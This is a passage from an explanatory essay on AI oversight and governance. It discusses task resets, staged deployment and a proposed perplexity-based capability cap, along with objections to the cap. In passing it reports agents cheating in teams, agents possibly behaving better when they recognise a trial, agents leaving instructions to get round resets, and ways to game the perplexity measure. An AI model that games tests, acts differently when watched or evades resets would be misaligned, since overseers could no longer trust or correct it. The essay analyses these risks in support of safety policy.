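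This is some evidence for using short tasks as a safety measure, but it comes from agents that were not trying to get round the reset. An agent that expected to be replaced could leave instructions for its successor, and a series of short tasks can still serve a long-term plan. Barak and Edelman thought that AI trained for short-term goals was unlikely to develop far-reaching ones, which would reduce this risk.

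People already interrupt agents often. Anthropic figures reposted by Ftrain compare METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary use of Anthropic's programming tool. METR put the model's time horizon at nearly five hours of human work. In ordinary use, 99.9% of turns ended within about 42 minutes, partly because the model paused for feedback and users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. As agents become more reliable, users may interrupt them less often, which would remove some of these checks.

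Releasing AI systems gradually can reveal problems that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* rejects the assumption that theory alone can predict every future problem, and the company learns partly by releasing its systems in stages. Test pilots similarly expand an aircraft's operating envelope a little at a time.

A successful trial may still leave a lot of risk. If 10,000 independent tasks produce no serious failure, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million tasks a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 serious failures daily. The trial also has to resemble later use. A trial of Vaid's agents working alone would have missed most of the cheating that appeared in teams, and an agent that recognised a trial might behave better during it. Developers also have to notice a failure to learn from it, and still be able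 to withdraw the system to limit the damage.

### A cap on capability

Developers could also agree not to build AI above a certain level of capability until they know how to control it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for setting that level. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Pachocki argues that training a model to predict text produces most of its intelligence, which other methods then put to use.

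OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that they didn't say where this limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

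Perplexity is useful partly because developers can measure it before they turn a model into an agent, when the model has had little chance to learn how to influence its tests. But the company being controlled still trains the model and takes the measurement. It can certainly work out how its controller behaves, and it has a commercial reason to look for loopholes.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, companies could easily manipulate it, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning instead. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

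OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from training done after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have blocked very little of it.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws relied too heavily on the size of pretraining. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's figures show that it sped up again in 2026. Regulators therefore need to watch both pretraining and the training that follows it, because either can become the main source of progress.

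Perplexity could be easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's perplexity is infinite even if it is extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps retrain models briefly to reveal hidden abilities.

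A temporary cap can also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose companies stop lowering their models' loss for six months but keep discovering better methods at the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year. They would build up an unused improvement of 0.078, which would have taken about three and a half years at the earlier rate. If the cap ended all at once, safety researchers might have to deal with the whole improvement in a single new model.

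Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because it would give people more time and companies could lift it gradually. They would prefer to limit the discovery of better training methods as well, so that less unused progress builds up. They also warn that later training alone may be enough to turn present models into superhuman AI researchers, which could find ways to build more capable AI without exceeding the cap.

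A perplexity cap would not guarantee that AI agents behaved safely, even if every company obeyed it. The agents in Vaid's experiments went from rarely cheating to cheating in most cases without any change in their weights, the numbers set during training, so their pretraining loss did not change either.
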